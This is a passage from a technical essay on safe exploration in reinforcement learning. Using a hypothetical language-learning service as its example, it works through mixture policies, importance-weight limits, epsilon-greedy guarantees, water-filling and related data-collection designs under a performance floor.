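| 0.2 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 40,000 | 4 million |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 160,000 | 32 million |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 1 million | 500 million |

Huang and colleagues' other algorithm deploys one deterministic policy at a time, and its N grows even faster, as 1/ε⁴, with the fewest deployments their theorem allows. With more deployments, the rate approaches 1/ε².

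Developers don't have to use the same ε for the accuracy and the permitted loss. If they want an accuracy of 0.02 but accept a loss of 0.2 while exploring, α stays at 0.02 and the total is 50 million visits instead of 500 million. The number of visits is then inversely proportional to the permitted loss and to the square of the accuracy.

The starting figure of 10,000 is only an illustration. The main term in Huang and colleagues' bound is H⁴d³/ε², where d is the number of features that describe a state and action. With ten features, ε = 0.2 and every other factor set to 1, this term comes to 250 million exploratory episodes per deployment. That number covers the hardest problem of this size, so a deployed service may need far fewer.

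### Weights of up to 50

Once the exploratory visits are in the log, developers may want to estimate the exploration policy's return by inverse propensity weighting. Write π(τ) for the probability that policy π chooses the whole sequence of actions in a visit τ, given the learner's responses. Under an episode mixture, the weight of the visit is

π_e(τ) / [ (1 − α) π_b(τ) + α π_e(τ) ].

The weight's denominator is at least α π_e(τ), so the weight can't exceed 1/α, which is 50 here. By the same argument, the weights for evaluating the baseline can't exceed 1/(1 − α), or about 1.02. In a step mixture, these limits apply to each exercise and multiply over the visit, so they become 1/αᴴ, or about 10¹⁷, for the exploration policy and 1/(1 − α)ᴴ, or about 1.22, for the baseline.

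Statisticians use the same device in computer simulation. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution, the target, by weighting draws from another. If the second distribution rarely produces cases that are common under the target, a few draws get very large weights. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed a *defensive mixture*, a sampling distribution that includes the target as one component, with share λ. No weight can then exceed 1/λ.

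In one of his tests, the target was a standard normal distribution, and he used 40 draws to estimate both its mean and the 1 per cent probability of a very high value. Sampling only around the high values estimated the probability well but the mean poorly, with a mean squared error of 16.4. Mixing in the target distribution with λ = 0.1 reduced the error for the mean to 0.096 and increased the error for the probability by only about a tenth.

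When the target is the exploration policy, the exploration share is a defensive share, λ, but an unusually small one. Hesterberg generally used λ between 0.1 and 0.5, and found that the exact value mattered little as long as it wasn't near 0. He could choose λ for accuracy alone because his draws were simulated and couldn't harm anyone.

The effect on accuracy depends on how developers use the weights. Suppose exploratory visits have an average total of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 2. In 10,000 visits, about 200 are exploratory, and their plain average has a standard error of 2/√200, or 0.14. If developers instead multiply each exploratory total by 50 and divide the sum by 10,000, the standard error is 0.25, about the same as for a plain average of 62 exploratory visits. The extra error arises because the number of exploratory visits is random. If there are 220 instead of 200, the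 weighted estimate is about 10 per cent too high, while the plain average is unaffected.

Developers can therefore avoid this extra noise by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of visits, or by correcting the estimate with a *control variate*, a measured quantity whose true average is known. Here, the known average is the expected number of exploratory visits. Owen and Zhou developed a general version of this correction in 2000. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) restates the guarantee that, with the best correction, the estimate is at least as precise as one based only on the draws from whichever component is best for the purpose. For the listening course, the corrected estimate is at least as precise as the plain average of 200 visits. The two are equally precise when the policies never choose the same sequence, so the weight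 of 50 reflects the same wait for data, and developers should not count it as a separate drawback.

He and Owen also recommend taking a fixed number of draws from each component. The service could do this by choosing one visit at random from every block of 50 to explore on. Each visit would still have a 2 per cent chance of being chosen, so the floor on the return would stay the same. Exactly 200 of every 10,000 visits would be exploratory.

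The limit of 1/α applies only when estimating the value of the exploration policy itself. Suppose that policy picks reading or listening at random before every exercise, and the developers want to evaluate a policy that always gives listening exercises. The exploration policy produces ten listening exercises in a row with probability 1/2¹⁰, so the weight of that sequence is 1,024/0.02 = 51,200. A deployment of 10,000 visits would probably contain no visit with that sequence.

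Some results suggest that the defensive share can shrink over time. Delyon and Portier (2019), in *Safe adaptive importance sampling*, mix a learned distribution with a broad "safe" one ("safe" refers to the estimate, not to users). They prove that the safe share can fall to zero without reducing long-run accuracy, provided it doesn't fall too quickly. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) gives a bound with one term that grows as the inverse of the defensive share. The error of the learned distribution multiplies this term, so a small share does little damage once that distribution is close to the ideal. A small share can do more damage when the distribution is far from the ideal, as it may be for a service that has never given a listening exercise.

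### Ten unfamiliar actions in a row

Waiting longer or weighting better doesn't help if the log never contains the behaviour that matters. Suppose the listening course produces a benefit only after all ten exercises, and the baseline never gives any of them. A step mixture with α = 0.02 attempts the full course with probability 0.02¹⁰, or about once in 10¹⁷ visits. At a billion visits a day, recording one attempt would take about 270,000 years. Matching the episode mixture's floor requires a step share of about 0.2 per cent, which lowers the probability to about 10⁻²⁷.

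An episode mixture attempts the course in 2 per cent of visits, or 200 times in a deployment of 10,000 visits. This rate depends on someone supplying a *directed* exploration policy, meaning one that deliberately gives all ten listening exercises, which it can finish because the mixture draws only once per visit. If the exploration policy instead chose at random between reading and listening for each exercise, the mixture would attempt the course once in 51,200 visits. With ten types of exercise instead of two, it would do so once in 500 billion.

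*Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) presents an algorithm that uses a directed exploration routine for some whole episodes, with a probability that depends on the episode number. The paper proves that, with enough episodes, the number of visits to every reachable state-action pair stays above a lower bound. The bound is proportional to the highest probability with which any policy could reach that pair, so states that are hard for every policy to reach still get few visits.

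A compromise between the two mixtures starts exploring at random steps and then continues for a while. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) argue in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* that the main weakness of ε-greedy is its lack of persistence. Their version repeats each random action for a random number of steps, which improved exploration on a large set of test problems. Suppose the language service repeats an exercise type for one to ten exercises, with each length equally likely. At the first exercise, the service starts exploring with probability 0.02, selects listening with probability 0.5 and repeats it for the whole visit with probability 0.1, so the learner gets the full course in about one visit in 1,000.

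Repetition works here because the ten actions are all of one type. If the useful sequence alternated between listening and speaking, repeating either one would miss it. *ETGL-DDPG* (2024) proves that a related method needs only a moderate amount of data if every multi-step plan has a probability at least on the order of one divided by the number of state-action pairs. Choosing uniformly among all possible sequences fails this condition once the sequences are long enough, because each extra exercise at least doubles the number of sequences.

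### When random single steps are enough

ε-greedy is a step mixture whose exploration policy picks uniformly among all A actions, so its ε is the exploration share α. It works well in many real problems, unlike in the ten-action example, which is deliberately extreme. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, explain this difference by measuring how easily small random deviations reveal a better policy.

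They call their measure the *myopic exploration gap*, written g below. Take the current policy π and any better policy π′. Let c be the smallest number, at least 1, for which exploring around π reaches every state and action at least 1/c times as often as π′ does, and at least 1/c times as often as π itself does. (This is the version for problems with a finite list of states and actions.) Then g is the largest value, over all choices of π′, of

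[ J(π′) − J(π) ] / √c.

The gap is large if a much better policy visits states that the system already reaches while exploring. Because π′ need not be the best policy, the system can also improve in stages. Dann and colleagues prove that the algorithm keeps a poor policy for at most a number of episodes proportional to 1/g², ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the problem's size. They also construct problems in which that rate is unavoidable.

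In the worst case, g is guaranteed only to be at least (α/A)^(H/2) times the current policy's shortfall. With ten exercises, two types of exercise and α = 0.02, the multiplier is 10⁻¹⁰. The shortfall is measured on a scale where the largest possible episode total is 1, so a one-point improvement in the language service counts as 0.1.

Three grid worlds with the same map and best route show how much the rewards matter. The system has 13 steps to get from start to goal. In the first version, it receives a reward only at the goal. In the second, it also finds small rewards, or "breadcrumbs", at regular intervals along the best route. In the third, the breadcrumbs lead to the wrong corner.

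With the language service's numbers, 1/g² is 4 × 10²⁰ when the only reward comes at the end. If a breadcrumb follows every second exercise, 1/g² is at most 4 million. If the breadcrumbs are misleading, the system quickly learns to follow the wrong trail, and then needs the same exponentially long search as when the only reward comes at the end.

For the language service, early listening exercises help guide exploration only if they earn more reward than the reading exercises they replace. Otherwise, the steady rewards for reading steer the system away from listening. The system must also be able to act on each discovery. Dann and colleagues' algorithm updates its policy after every episode, so once it has found the first intermediate reward, it can explore from there. A step mixture with a fixed baseline has to make all the unfamiliar choices again in every visit. The language service can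 update its policy only between deployments, so following five intermediate rewards one at a time would take at least five deployments.

Random steps are also enough when actions hardly affect what happens next. If each exercise leaves the learner's later behaviour unchanged, g is at least √(α/A) times the shortfall, with no reduction for the length of the visit. For a one-point improvement, this lower bound is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so 1/g² is at most 10,000. Many recommendation and ranking services may be close to this case.

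According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), ε-greedy in a single-step problem with A actions gives each action roughly αt/A exploratory trials by round t, where α is the share of exploration. A good share for T rounds is proportional to (A/T)^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. For two actions and a million rounds, that is about 1.3 per cent, ignoring constants, so a small share can be sensible even without a safety requirement.

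Regret then grows as T^(2/3), where T is the number of episodes, so halving the average loss per episode takes 8 times as many episodes. For ten-step episodes in the worst case, Dann and colleagues' bound grows as T^(11/12), so halving the average loss takes 4,096 times as many. With the adjusted mixtures of Li and colleagues, regret grows as T^(1/2), so halving the average loss takes 4 times as many.

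A small g doesn't prove that ε-greedy will fail. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) describes an easy problem in which the system only has to choose actions that give an immediate reward of 1. With ten steps and ten actions, the paper's measure puts the data needed on the order of 1,000 episodes, while 1/g² is ten billion. Dann and colleagues' result is therefore more useful for showing that random steps will work than for showing that they won't.

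Random steps don't always suffice, even when every state is reachable. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) studies systems that first act entirely at random and then use what they have learned. It uses a simple chain of states to show that short routes between all states, which are enough for some directed methods, aren't enough for random exploration.

### How much of the cost is avoidable

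A small share of exploration can be practical for services with plenty of traffic, which Huang and colleagues assume some have. At a million visits a day, the 500,000 visits in the example take half a day. But Huang and colleagues also point out that a deployment can't include more episodes than the service has customers or patients. A step mixture that needs 10¹⁷ visits is impractical with ordinary traffic, however long the operator is willing to wait.

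The 9,800 or so baseline visits in each deployment are also useful as a control group. If their totals also have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the baseline's average is 0.02, practically the same as with no exploration. To estimate the difference between the two policies with the same precision, a 2 per cent share needs about 13 times as many visits as an equal split. This is less than the ratio of the shares, which is 25, because an equal split improves the estimate for the exploration policy but makes the one for the baseline less precise.

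Baseline data can also evaluate policies that differ only slightly from the baseline, without any exploration policy, provided the baseline makes some choices at random. Suppose the baseline ends each visit with an easy or a hard text, chosen with equal probability, and the developers consider choosing the hard text three times in four. The weights are 1.5 for the hard text and 0.5 for the easy one, so 10,000 baseline visits give roughly as much information as 8,000 visits under the new policy.

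Any method that protects users has to give up some information. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, note that minimising regret makes it harder to estimate how much better one treatment is than another, because the system collects few observations of the treatments that seem worse. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) proves a lower bound on this trade-off for experiments in which one person's treatment can affect another's result. Beyond a certain point, reducing either regret or estimation error increases the other.

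Adjusting the share of exploration saves the most time when the exploration policy turns out to be nearly as good as the baseline. Suppose the permitted loss is 0.16 points per visit and each exploratory visit loses 5 points. No method can then give more than 0.16/5 = 3.2 per cent of visits to the exploration policy, so collecting 10,000 exploratory visits takes at least 312,500 visits in total. The fixed share of 2 per cent, which allows for a loss of all 8 points, takes 500,000 visits, or 1.6 times the minimum. If each exploratory visit loses only 0.5 points, the minimum falls to 31,250 visits, and the fixed share takes 16 times as long as necessary.

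Simulated treatment experiments also suggest that a very small share of exploration is a poor choice when the safety margin allows more. Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, simulated a choice among six treatments for a population of 100 million. Thompson sampling, one of the algorithms they considered, picks each treatment with the probability that it is best, given the data so far. As evidence builds up, it gives nearly all its trials to the apparent winner, so it takes a long time to confirm that choice. Giving more trials to a plausible challenger greatly shortened the experiment and hardly changed total regret, which included regret from treating people after the experiment ended.

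The simulation had no floor on performance during the experiment, and the theory assumes that the benefit of finding a better treatment far outweighs the losses during the search. A service with few users or nearly identical options may do better to settle early for an adequate policy. For a large service, the result supports using as much of the safety margin as the evidence allows.

Qin and Russo's simulation also included ε-greedy, which took much longer and had more regret than the version that tested plausible challengers. One reason is that ε-greedy gave clearly inferior treatments as many exploratory trials as promising ones. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) likewise finds that mixing a uniformly random policy into the deployed policy is generally not the best way to collect data under a safety limit. Choosing a better exploration policy may therefore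 let developers shorten the wait without raising α.

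## Which exploration policy to mix in

When each decision is independent, developers can calculate the best exploration policy for a given safety requirement. They can't do this for a visit of ten exercises, because they don't know how learners will respond to an unfamiliar sequence. The single-decision case is still useful because it shows how random exploration wastes part of the safety margin.

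### Every safe policy is a mixture

Suppose the language service has grown and now gives speaking exercises 10 per cent of the time, listening exercises 30 per cent and reading exercises 60 per cent. No exercise affects the next one, and the developers want to learn about all three types. Zhu and Kveton use these probabilities, (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), as an example in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*. They require the policy that collects the data to earn at least a fraction s of the baseline's reward, whatever the rewards turn out to be. (Here s is a number, not a state.) With rewards r(a) between 0 and 1, the requirement is

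Σ π(a) r(a) ≥ s × Σ π_b(a) r(a), for every possible r.

This holds exactly when π(a) ≥ s × π_b(a) for every action a. If the new policy gave reading exercises less than s times their old probability, it would fail when reading earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Conversely, if the inequality holds for every action, multiplying it by r(a) and summing over all actions gives the requirement.

The condition has a simple consequence. Subtract sπ_b from π. The remainder is never negative and adds up to 1 − s, so dividing it by 1 − s gives a probability distribution, π_e. Therefore

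π = s π_b + (1 − s) π_e.

A policy is therefore safe for all possible rewards exactly when it is a mixture with α = 1 − s, so the developers only have to choose π_e.

A common choice is to pick among all actions with equal probability. Zhu and Kveton judge it by the lowest probability that the resulting policy gives to any action, because the rarest action is the one the data say least about. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of an inverse propensity estimate from n decisions is at most

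(1 / lowest probability) × √[ log(2/δ) / (2n) ].

The number of decisions needed for a given error bound is therefore proportional to 1/(lowest probability)². The table compares four policies for s = 0.8. The last column shows how much data each policy needs relative to the best one.

| Policy | Speaking | Listening | Reading | Relative data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.8 |
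| 20% uniform share | 0.147 | 0.307 | 0.547 | 3.1 |
| 45% uniform share | 0.205 | 0.315 | 0.48 | 1.6 |
| Water-filling | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 1 |

Giving a uniform policy a 20 per cent share is safe but wastes a third of the exploration on reading exercises, which the baseline already gives most of the time. The probability of reading falls from 0.6 to 0.547, or 91 per cent of its old value, so the mixture guarantees 91 per cent of the baseline's reward when the developers asked for only 80.

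They can raise the uniform share to 45 per cent before the probability of giving a reading exercise falls to its minimum of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. This is consistent with the earlier rule that a share α can lose up to a fraction α of the return. That rule covers any exploration policy, including one that earns nothing, whereas uniform choice still gives reading exercises a third of the time. Written in the form above, the 45 per cent uniform policy is a mixture with α = 0.2 and exploration policy (0.625, 0.375, 0).

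### Filling up the rarest actions first

Zhu and Kveton find the best policy with a method they call *water-filling*:

1. Multiply each baseline probability by s. This gives the minimums, (0.08, 0.24, 0.48), and leaves 0.2 to hand out.
2. Raise the lowest probability until it equals the next lowest. Speaking goes from 0.08 to 0.24, which uses 0.16.
3. Raise those two together. The remaining 0.04 takes both to 0.26, and the process stops because nothing is left.

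The exploration policy is therefore (0.9, 0.1, 0), which gives speaking exercises nine times in ten and never gives a reading exercise. No safe policy has a higher minimum probability, because raising speaking and listening above 0.26 would mean taking probability from reading, which is already as low as the requirement allows. If the requirement were 55 per cent or less, the developers could make all three types equally likely.

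For an error of at most 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, the bound requires about 10,900 decisions with water-filling, 17,600 with the 45 per cent uniform share and 34,300 with the 20 per cent share. These figures probably overstate the difference. If the developers simply average the outcomes of each exercise type, precision depends on the number of outcomes, which is proportional to the probability rather than its square. Water-filling's saving is then smaller but still useful, as the two uniform mixtures need about 1.3 and 1.8 times as much data.

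Water-filling has no advantage over a well-chosen uniform share for the original language service, whose baseline gives only reading exercises. If the developers add speaking and listening and require 98 per cent of the old reward, water-filling gives each new type a probability of 1 per cent. A 3 per cent uniform share does the same, because it is split equally among the three types. Zhu and Kveton prove that uniform mixing, with the largest safe share, is worse than water-filling only if the baseline's probabilities take more than two different values and the safety requirement isn't too loose. If a baseline always picks the same action, developers mainly need to avoid exploring that action again.

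When the service distinguishes between kinds of learner, it has to apply water-filling to each kind separately. Otherwise the requirement could fail if only one kind of learner earns any reward.

### Using what the developers already know

Guarding against every possible reward is very cautious. The developers usually have some idea of how each exercise performs, and Zhu and Kveton let them specify a range for each action's expected reward. An action's probability may then fall below s times its baseline value if the other actions are certain to make up for the lost reward.

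Suppose earlier data show that speaking and listening exercises each earn at least 0.2 and that reading earns at most 0.7. In the least favourable case, speaking and listening each earn 0.2 and reading earns 0.7. The baseline then earns 0.5 per exercise, so the new policy must earn at least 0.4. The policy (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) earns 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.28 = 0.4. It raises the lowest probability from 0.26 to 0.3 and lowers reading's probability from 0.48 to 0.4. It is a mixture with an exploration share of one third instead of one fifth. The developers can find such policies by linear programming.

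The guarantee now depends on the ranges being correct. If speaking exercises actually earned nothing, then in the same case the new policy would earn 0.34 and the baseline would earn 0.48, so the service would keep only 71 per cent of the baseline's reward.

A service with hundreds of exercises has another problem. If it treats each of 500 exercises as unrelated to the others, at least one has a probability of 1/500 or less. Zhu and Kveton therefore also use a linear model, in which each exercise has a list of features, such as its length and difficulty, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. Write the features of exercise a as a vector x_a. The quantity to minimise is then

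max over a of x_aᵀ G⁻¹ x_a, where G = Σ π(a) x_a x_aᵀ.

This measures the uncertainty about the exercise for which the data are least informative. When every exercise has a separate feature, it equals 1 divided by the lowest probability. With five shared features and no safety requirement, it can be as low as 5, however many exercises there are, because each outcome also gives information about similar exercises. This reduction depends on the linear model being approximately right.

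A two-action example shows how much prior reward estimates can matter. The baseline picks the first action 20 per cent of the time, and the data-collecting policy must earn at least 90 per cent of the baseline's reward. If the estimated rewards are 1 and 2, the baseline already picks the better action most of the time, and the best safe policy raises the first action's probability only to 0.33. If the estimates are 2 and 1, exploring the first action is likely to increase the reward, and the best safe policy picks both actions equally often. Mixing a 10 per cent share of uniform exploration into the baseline gives the first action a probability of 0.23 in either case, so this mixture needs about 1.4 times as much data as the best safe policy in the first case and 2.2 times as much in the second.

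Zhu and Kveton also tested the linear version on 50 randomly generated problems with 100 actions each, and on images of handwritten digits, where choosing an image of one particular digit earned the reward. Their design met the safety requirement and gave more informative data than a uniform mixture. On the digits, it did nearly as well as a design with no safety requirement. But the uniform mixture in these tests gave uniform exploration only the small share 1 − s, as in the 20 per cent row of the table above, so the advantage over a mixture with the largest safe uniform share would be smaller.

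The algorithm SafePE repeats this design as data arrive. Each phase uses the previous phase's data to set the reward ranges, computes a new safe policy and drops clearly inferior actions. Each phase is designed to halve the error, which takes roughly four times as much data, so the number of policy changes grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. This suits a service that can change its policy only between deployments. SafePE keeps the cumulative reward above a set fraction of what a default action would have earned, and it assumes that the developers know that action's expected reward.

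### Collecting data to judge a particular policy

Water-filling is meant for developers who want to learn about every action. Developers often want to know only whether one new policy is better than the baseline, and in that case some actions are irrelevant.

Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, give an example with three actions, where the baseline policy has action probabilities (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and the new policy has (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). Both policies take the third action half the time, so its reward cancels out of the difference between their returns. Without a safety requirement, the data should come equally from the first two actions. In general, the probability of each action should be proportional to the absolute difference between the two policies' probabilities for it.

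Their method, SEPEC, adds the same safety condition as above, that no action may fall below s times its baseline probability. It then minimises

Σ [ π_new(a) − π_b(a) ]² / π(a),

which is proportional to an upper limit on the variance of the estimated difference. For s = 0.8, the minimums are (0.32, 0.08, 0.4), and the best use of the remaining 0.2 is to give it all to the second action. The policy is then (0.32, 0.28, 0.4). If the developers instead used the new policy itself as the exploration policy, with a 20 per cent share, they would get (0.34, 0.16, 0.5) and would need about 1.4 times as much data for the same limit on the variance. Half of that exploration would go to the third action, which says nothing about the comparison.

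Water-filling happens to give the same answer as SEPEC here. Under the looser requirement of s = 0.5, water-filling makes all three actions equally likely, while SEPEC keeps the third at its minimum of 0.25 and gives the others 0.375 each. Water-filling then needs about 13 per cent more data for this comparison, but its data would be more useful for judging other policies later.

Wan and colleagues criticise mixtures for restricting developers to a small class of policies. This criticism is correct if the exploration policy is fixed in advance, for example as uniform choice or as the new policy itself. But when the developers know nothing about the rewards, every policy that satisfies SEPEC's safety condition is a mixture, so SEPEC's improvement is a better choice of exploration policy.

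In simulations with ten actions, 500 decisions and some earlier data, SEPEC almost never violated the requirement. It estimated the difference more accurately than Zhu and Kveton's design or a mixture with the new policy, and detected a real improvement more often. When the permitted loss was very small, splitting decisions equally between the two policies or choosing actions uniformly at random was slightly more accurate than SEPEC, but both risked large losses.

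Douglas and colleagues study the related question of which policy should collect the data when there is no safety floor and the only aim is an accurate inverse propensity estimate. They consider single decisions with a reward of 0 or 1, such as recommending a song that the user either plays or doesn't play. Their answer depends on what the developers know beforehand.

| Known beforehand | Policy that should collect the data |
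|---|---|
| Nothing | choose all actions equally often |
| Expected rewards | choose actions with higher rewards more often |
| The policy to be judged | use that policy |
| Both | multiply that policy's probabilities by the square root of each action's expected reward, then rescale |

The first row is a worst-case, or *minimax*, result. Uniform choice minimises the largest possible error when any policy may need judging and any rewards are possible. This fits with water-filling, which spreads probability as evenly as the safety requirement allows. Both results depend on the developers knowing nothing about the rewards or the policy they want to judge. Once they know something about either, uniform choice is no longer the best option.

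In one simulation with 10,000 items, the policy being evaluated chose among the ten with the highest expected rewards. One data-collecting policy chose among the ten items that looked best according to imperfect estimates, and the other chose uniformly among all 10,000. The evaluation was about as accurate with 1,000 observations from the first policy as with 100,000 from the second. Uniform choice picks one of the ten relevant items only about once in a thousand observations, so 100,000 observations contain only about 100 useful outcomes.

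This is a very favourable case for targeted data collection, because the developers already had good estimates and knew roughly which items mattered. If an important item is missing from their list, the resulting error doesn't shrink with more data. The simulation is a strong argument against uniform exploration in a large catalogue, but it provides little evidence about a service that has never tried most of its catalogue and can't predict the results.

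The policy in the last row of the table estimates the new policy's value more accurately than running the new policy would, and it earns at least as much reward. For example, suppose two items have expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, and the new policy picks the better one only 10 per cent of the time. According to the formula, the data-collecting policy should pick it 25 per cent of the time. It then earns 0.3 per decision, compared with 0.18 for the new policy, and the variance of the estimate is about a quarter lower.

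Part of this gain comes from the estimator, however. Basic inverse propensity weighting is affected by the size of the rewards as well as by how much they vary. If the developers averaged each item's outcomes separately and then combined the averages, only the variation would matter. Both items' rewards vary equally, so the developers should then pick the better item 10 per cent of the time, as the policy being evaluated does. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that their results are specific to inverse propensity weighting and leave other estimators to future work.

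They also warn against trusting noisy reward estimates. If the noise is large, a policy based on the estimates can do worse than uniform choice. Their remedy is to move each estimate part of the way towards the average across actions, by a weight equal to

noise variance / (noise variance + true variance between actions).

For example, if the two variances are equal and the average is 0.6, an estimate of 0.8 becomes 0.7. Developers can calculate the weight from logged outcomes that they didn't use to make the estimates.

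### Exploring over a whole visit

The result about safe policies and mixtures carries over to whole episodes in one respect. Suppose a policy must earn at least a fraction s of the baseline's return however non-negative rewards are assigned to combinations of step, state and action. Then it must reach each combination at least s times as often, on average, as the baseline does. The same subtraction as before shows that its average number of visits to each combination matches that of an episode mixture with α = 1 − s.

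But developers can't apply water-filling directly to these combinations, because they can set the probability of a listening exercise but not the probability that a learner reaches the eighth exercise still willing to try one. An exploration policy has to get learners into unfamiliar states as well as choose unfamiliar actions there.

Optimistic policies, such as the one in Huang and colleagues' Mixture Policy Strategy, choose whatever looks best under favourable assumptions. This makes efficient use of each exploratory visit, but it can also lose many points on those visits. Suppose the baseline earns 8 points per visit. One listening course is estimated from the data to earn 3 points, give or take 6, and another 7 points, give or take 1.5. An optimistic policy tries the first course first because its upper limit is higher, at 9 points compared with 8.5. But the first course will probably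 earn 5 points less per visit than the baseline, while the second would probably earn only 1 point less. This is acceptable if the share of exploratory visits is small enough to cover the worst case. Otherwise, the developers need an exploration policy that takes likely losses into account.

One possibility is to explore only with policies that have already passed a safety test. Cohen, Yu and Wright propose this in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*. They note that two policies can perform equally well while acting differently in many situations, so a service can gather varied data by running several good policies at once. Each round has these steps:

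1. Put a fifth of the logged episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Learn one candidate policy from the whole training set and others from random resamples of it, so that the candidates differ.
3. Blend each candidate with an earlier policy, as Thomas and colleagues do, to limit how far it can depart from known behaviour.
4. Estimate each candidate's return from the test set and keep those whose lower confidence bound is high enough, with a correction for testing several at once.
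5. Divide the next round's episodes equally among the policies that passed. If none did, keep the current ones.

Data from a single policy give precise estimates only for policies that behave similarly, so the next safety test tends to favour near-copies of the current policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that an equal division among several policies is the best protection against an uneven test when the next candidates are still unknown. Compared with picking one of the policies at random, an equal division makes the variances of the estimates more equal, which gives unusual candidates a fairer chance, but it doesn't reduce the average variance.

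In a simulated grid of 16 squares, the diverse method found an optimal policy after 16 rounds on average, while an otherwise similar method that ran one policy at a time took 22, a difference of 240 episodes at 40 episodes per round. The single-policy method failed to find an optimal policy in 5 of 50 runs, while the diverse method always found one. In two other standard control problems, the diverse method's total reward over all rounds was only 3 and 5 per cent higher. The rate of wrongly approved policies stayed well below the permitted 5 per cent throughout.

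The benefit is largest when many different policies perform about equally well. The grid had fewer near-optimal policies, and they were more alike. Cohen and colleagues expect their method to do no worse than the single-policy method in such cases, because it then runs whatever policy passes.

Every candidate must pass a test on existing data, which is a bigger limitation for the language service. The reading-only baseline's logs contain no listening exercises, so any candidate that assigns them would probably fail. Diverse exploration could help once the service had some outcomes for each type of exercise, but the first outcomes would have to come from another source.

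A learned model can sometimes fill this gap. Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024), in *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, train a simulator on the logged data and then train ten policies inside it. The training objective combines predicted reward, a safety term and a diversity bonus, which is the distance between the predicted paths of the two most similar policies. If the bonus used the average distance, it could be large even when nine policies were almost identical and the tenth did something extreme.

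The experiments tested two safety rules on a simulated industrial control problem. One kept three control settings within a fixed range, which requires knowing exactly how each action changes the settings. The other penalised actions that were unlikely under the logged behaviour. All ten policies collected data in each round, but the table reports only the performance of the one that had no diversity bonus. Performance is measured as average cost, with standard errors, so lower numbers are better.

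| Safety rule | Initial data | Final cost without diversity | Final cost with diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range, 4 rounds | 216.5 | 188.9 ± 4.8 | 182.7 ± 1.2 |
| Penalty for unusual actions, 3 rounds | 234.0 | 196.8 ± 15.2 | 194.0 ± 1.4 |

Most of the improvement came from repeatedly collecting data and retraining. The extra gain from diversity was smaller and less certain: 6.2 with the fixed range, slightly above the larger standard error, and 2.8 with the penalty, well below it. Both figures come from only a few repetitions (the paper gives the number as three in one place and six in another). Diversity also made the results more consistent, which may matter more to an operator than the extra gain. But the reported costs leave out the nine other policies, which did most of the exploring. The experiment therefore suggests that diverse data can produce a better final policy, but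 it doesn't show how much collecting that data costs.

*SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) returns to the narrower aim of judging one policy, now over a sequence of steps. At the last step, the best data come from choosing each action in proportion to its probability under that policy times the standard deviation of its reward. Suppose the policy gives reading and listening exercises equally often, and their rewards have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. The service should then choose listening 75 per cent of the time, because its average reward takes more outcomes to estimate precisely. At earlier steps, the calculation also includes the uncertainty in the states each action leads to.

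SaVeR keeps a cumulative budget, computed from cautious estimates of how earlier episodes did on a separate safety measure. If the budget is negative, SaVeR runs the baseline. Otherwise, the choice depends on the episode. During the first √K of K episodes (the first 100 of 10,000, for example), it runs an exploration policy to learn how safe each action is. In later episodes, it runs a policy based on the calculation above.

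The rule as printed uses only the budget left by past episodes, so an exploratory episode can take the total below the limit, and later baseline episodes have to make up the shortfall. Wu and colleagues' Conservative UCB avoids this by checking what the budget would be after the next action.

Sometimes the most informative action is also the most harmful. In an example by Mukherjee and colleagues with a permitted loss of 10 per cent, three actions score 0.5, 0.6 and 0 on the safety measure. The first is the baseline, and the third has 250 times the reward variance of the others. If the policy being evaluated takes all three equally often, choosing the third action about 89 per cent of the time would give the best data. But to keep the average score at 0.45 or above, the service can choose it at most 25 per cent of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that in such cases no safe method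 can approach the accuracy of an unrestricted one at the usual rate.

In problems without this conflict, SaVeR provably approaches the accuracy of a safe method that knows the true variances. It also gave more accurate estimates than SEPEC in two single-decision simulations, one based on real film ratings, and ran the baseline less often. In two small sequential problems, it did better than a method that runs the policy being evaluated whenever the budget allows. The theory assumes that the developers already know how each action changes the state, which is unrealistic for learners.

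### Milder exploration allows a larger share

The choice of exploration policy also affects how large α can be. If an exploratory visit can cost at most c points compared with a baseline visit, an episode mixture stays within a permitted loss when

α ≤ permitted loss / c.

Suppose the permitted loss is 0.1 points per visit. Then α can be 1 per cent if an exploratory visit may lose 10 points, and 10 per cent if it loses at most 1 point. Over 10,000 visits, the first policy gets 100 exploratory visits and the second gets 1,000.

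More visits don't necessarily mean more information. Suppose the higher-loss policy gives the full course of ten listening exercises, and the lower-loss policy follows the baseline for nine exercises and then gives one listening exercise. Both produce 1,000 listening exercises per deployment. The lower-loss policy spreads them over ten times as many visits, which gives better evidence of how different learners respond to one recording but no direct evidence about the full course. For a given permitted loss, the better policy provides more useful information per point lost, and which information is useful depends on the decision the developers have to make.

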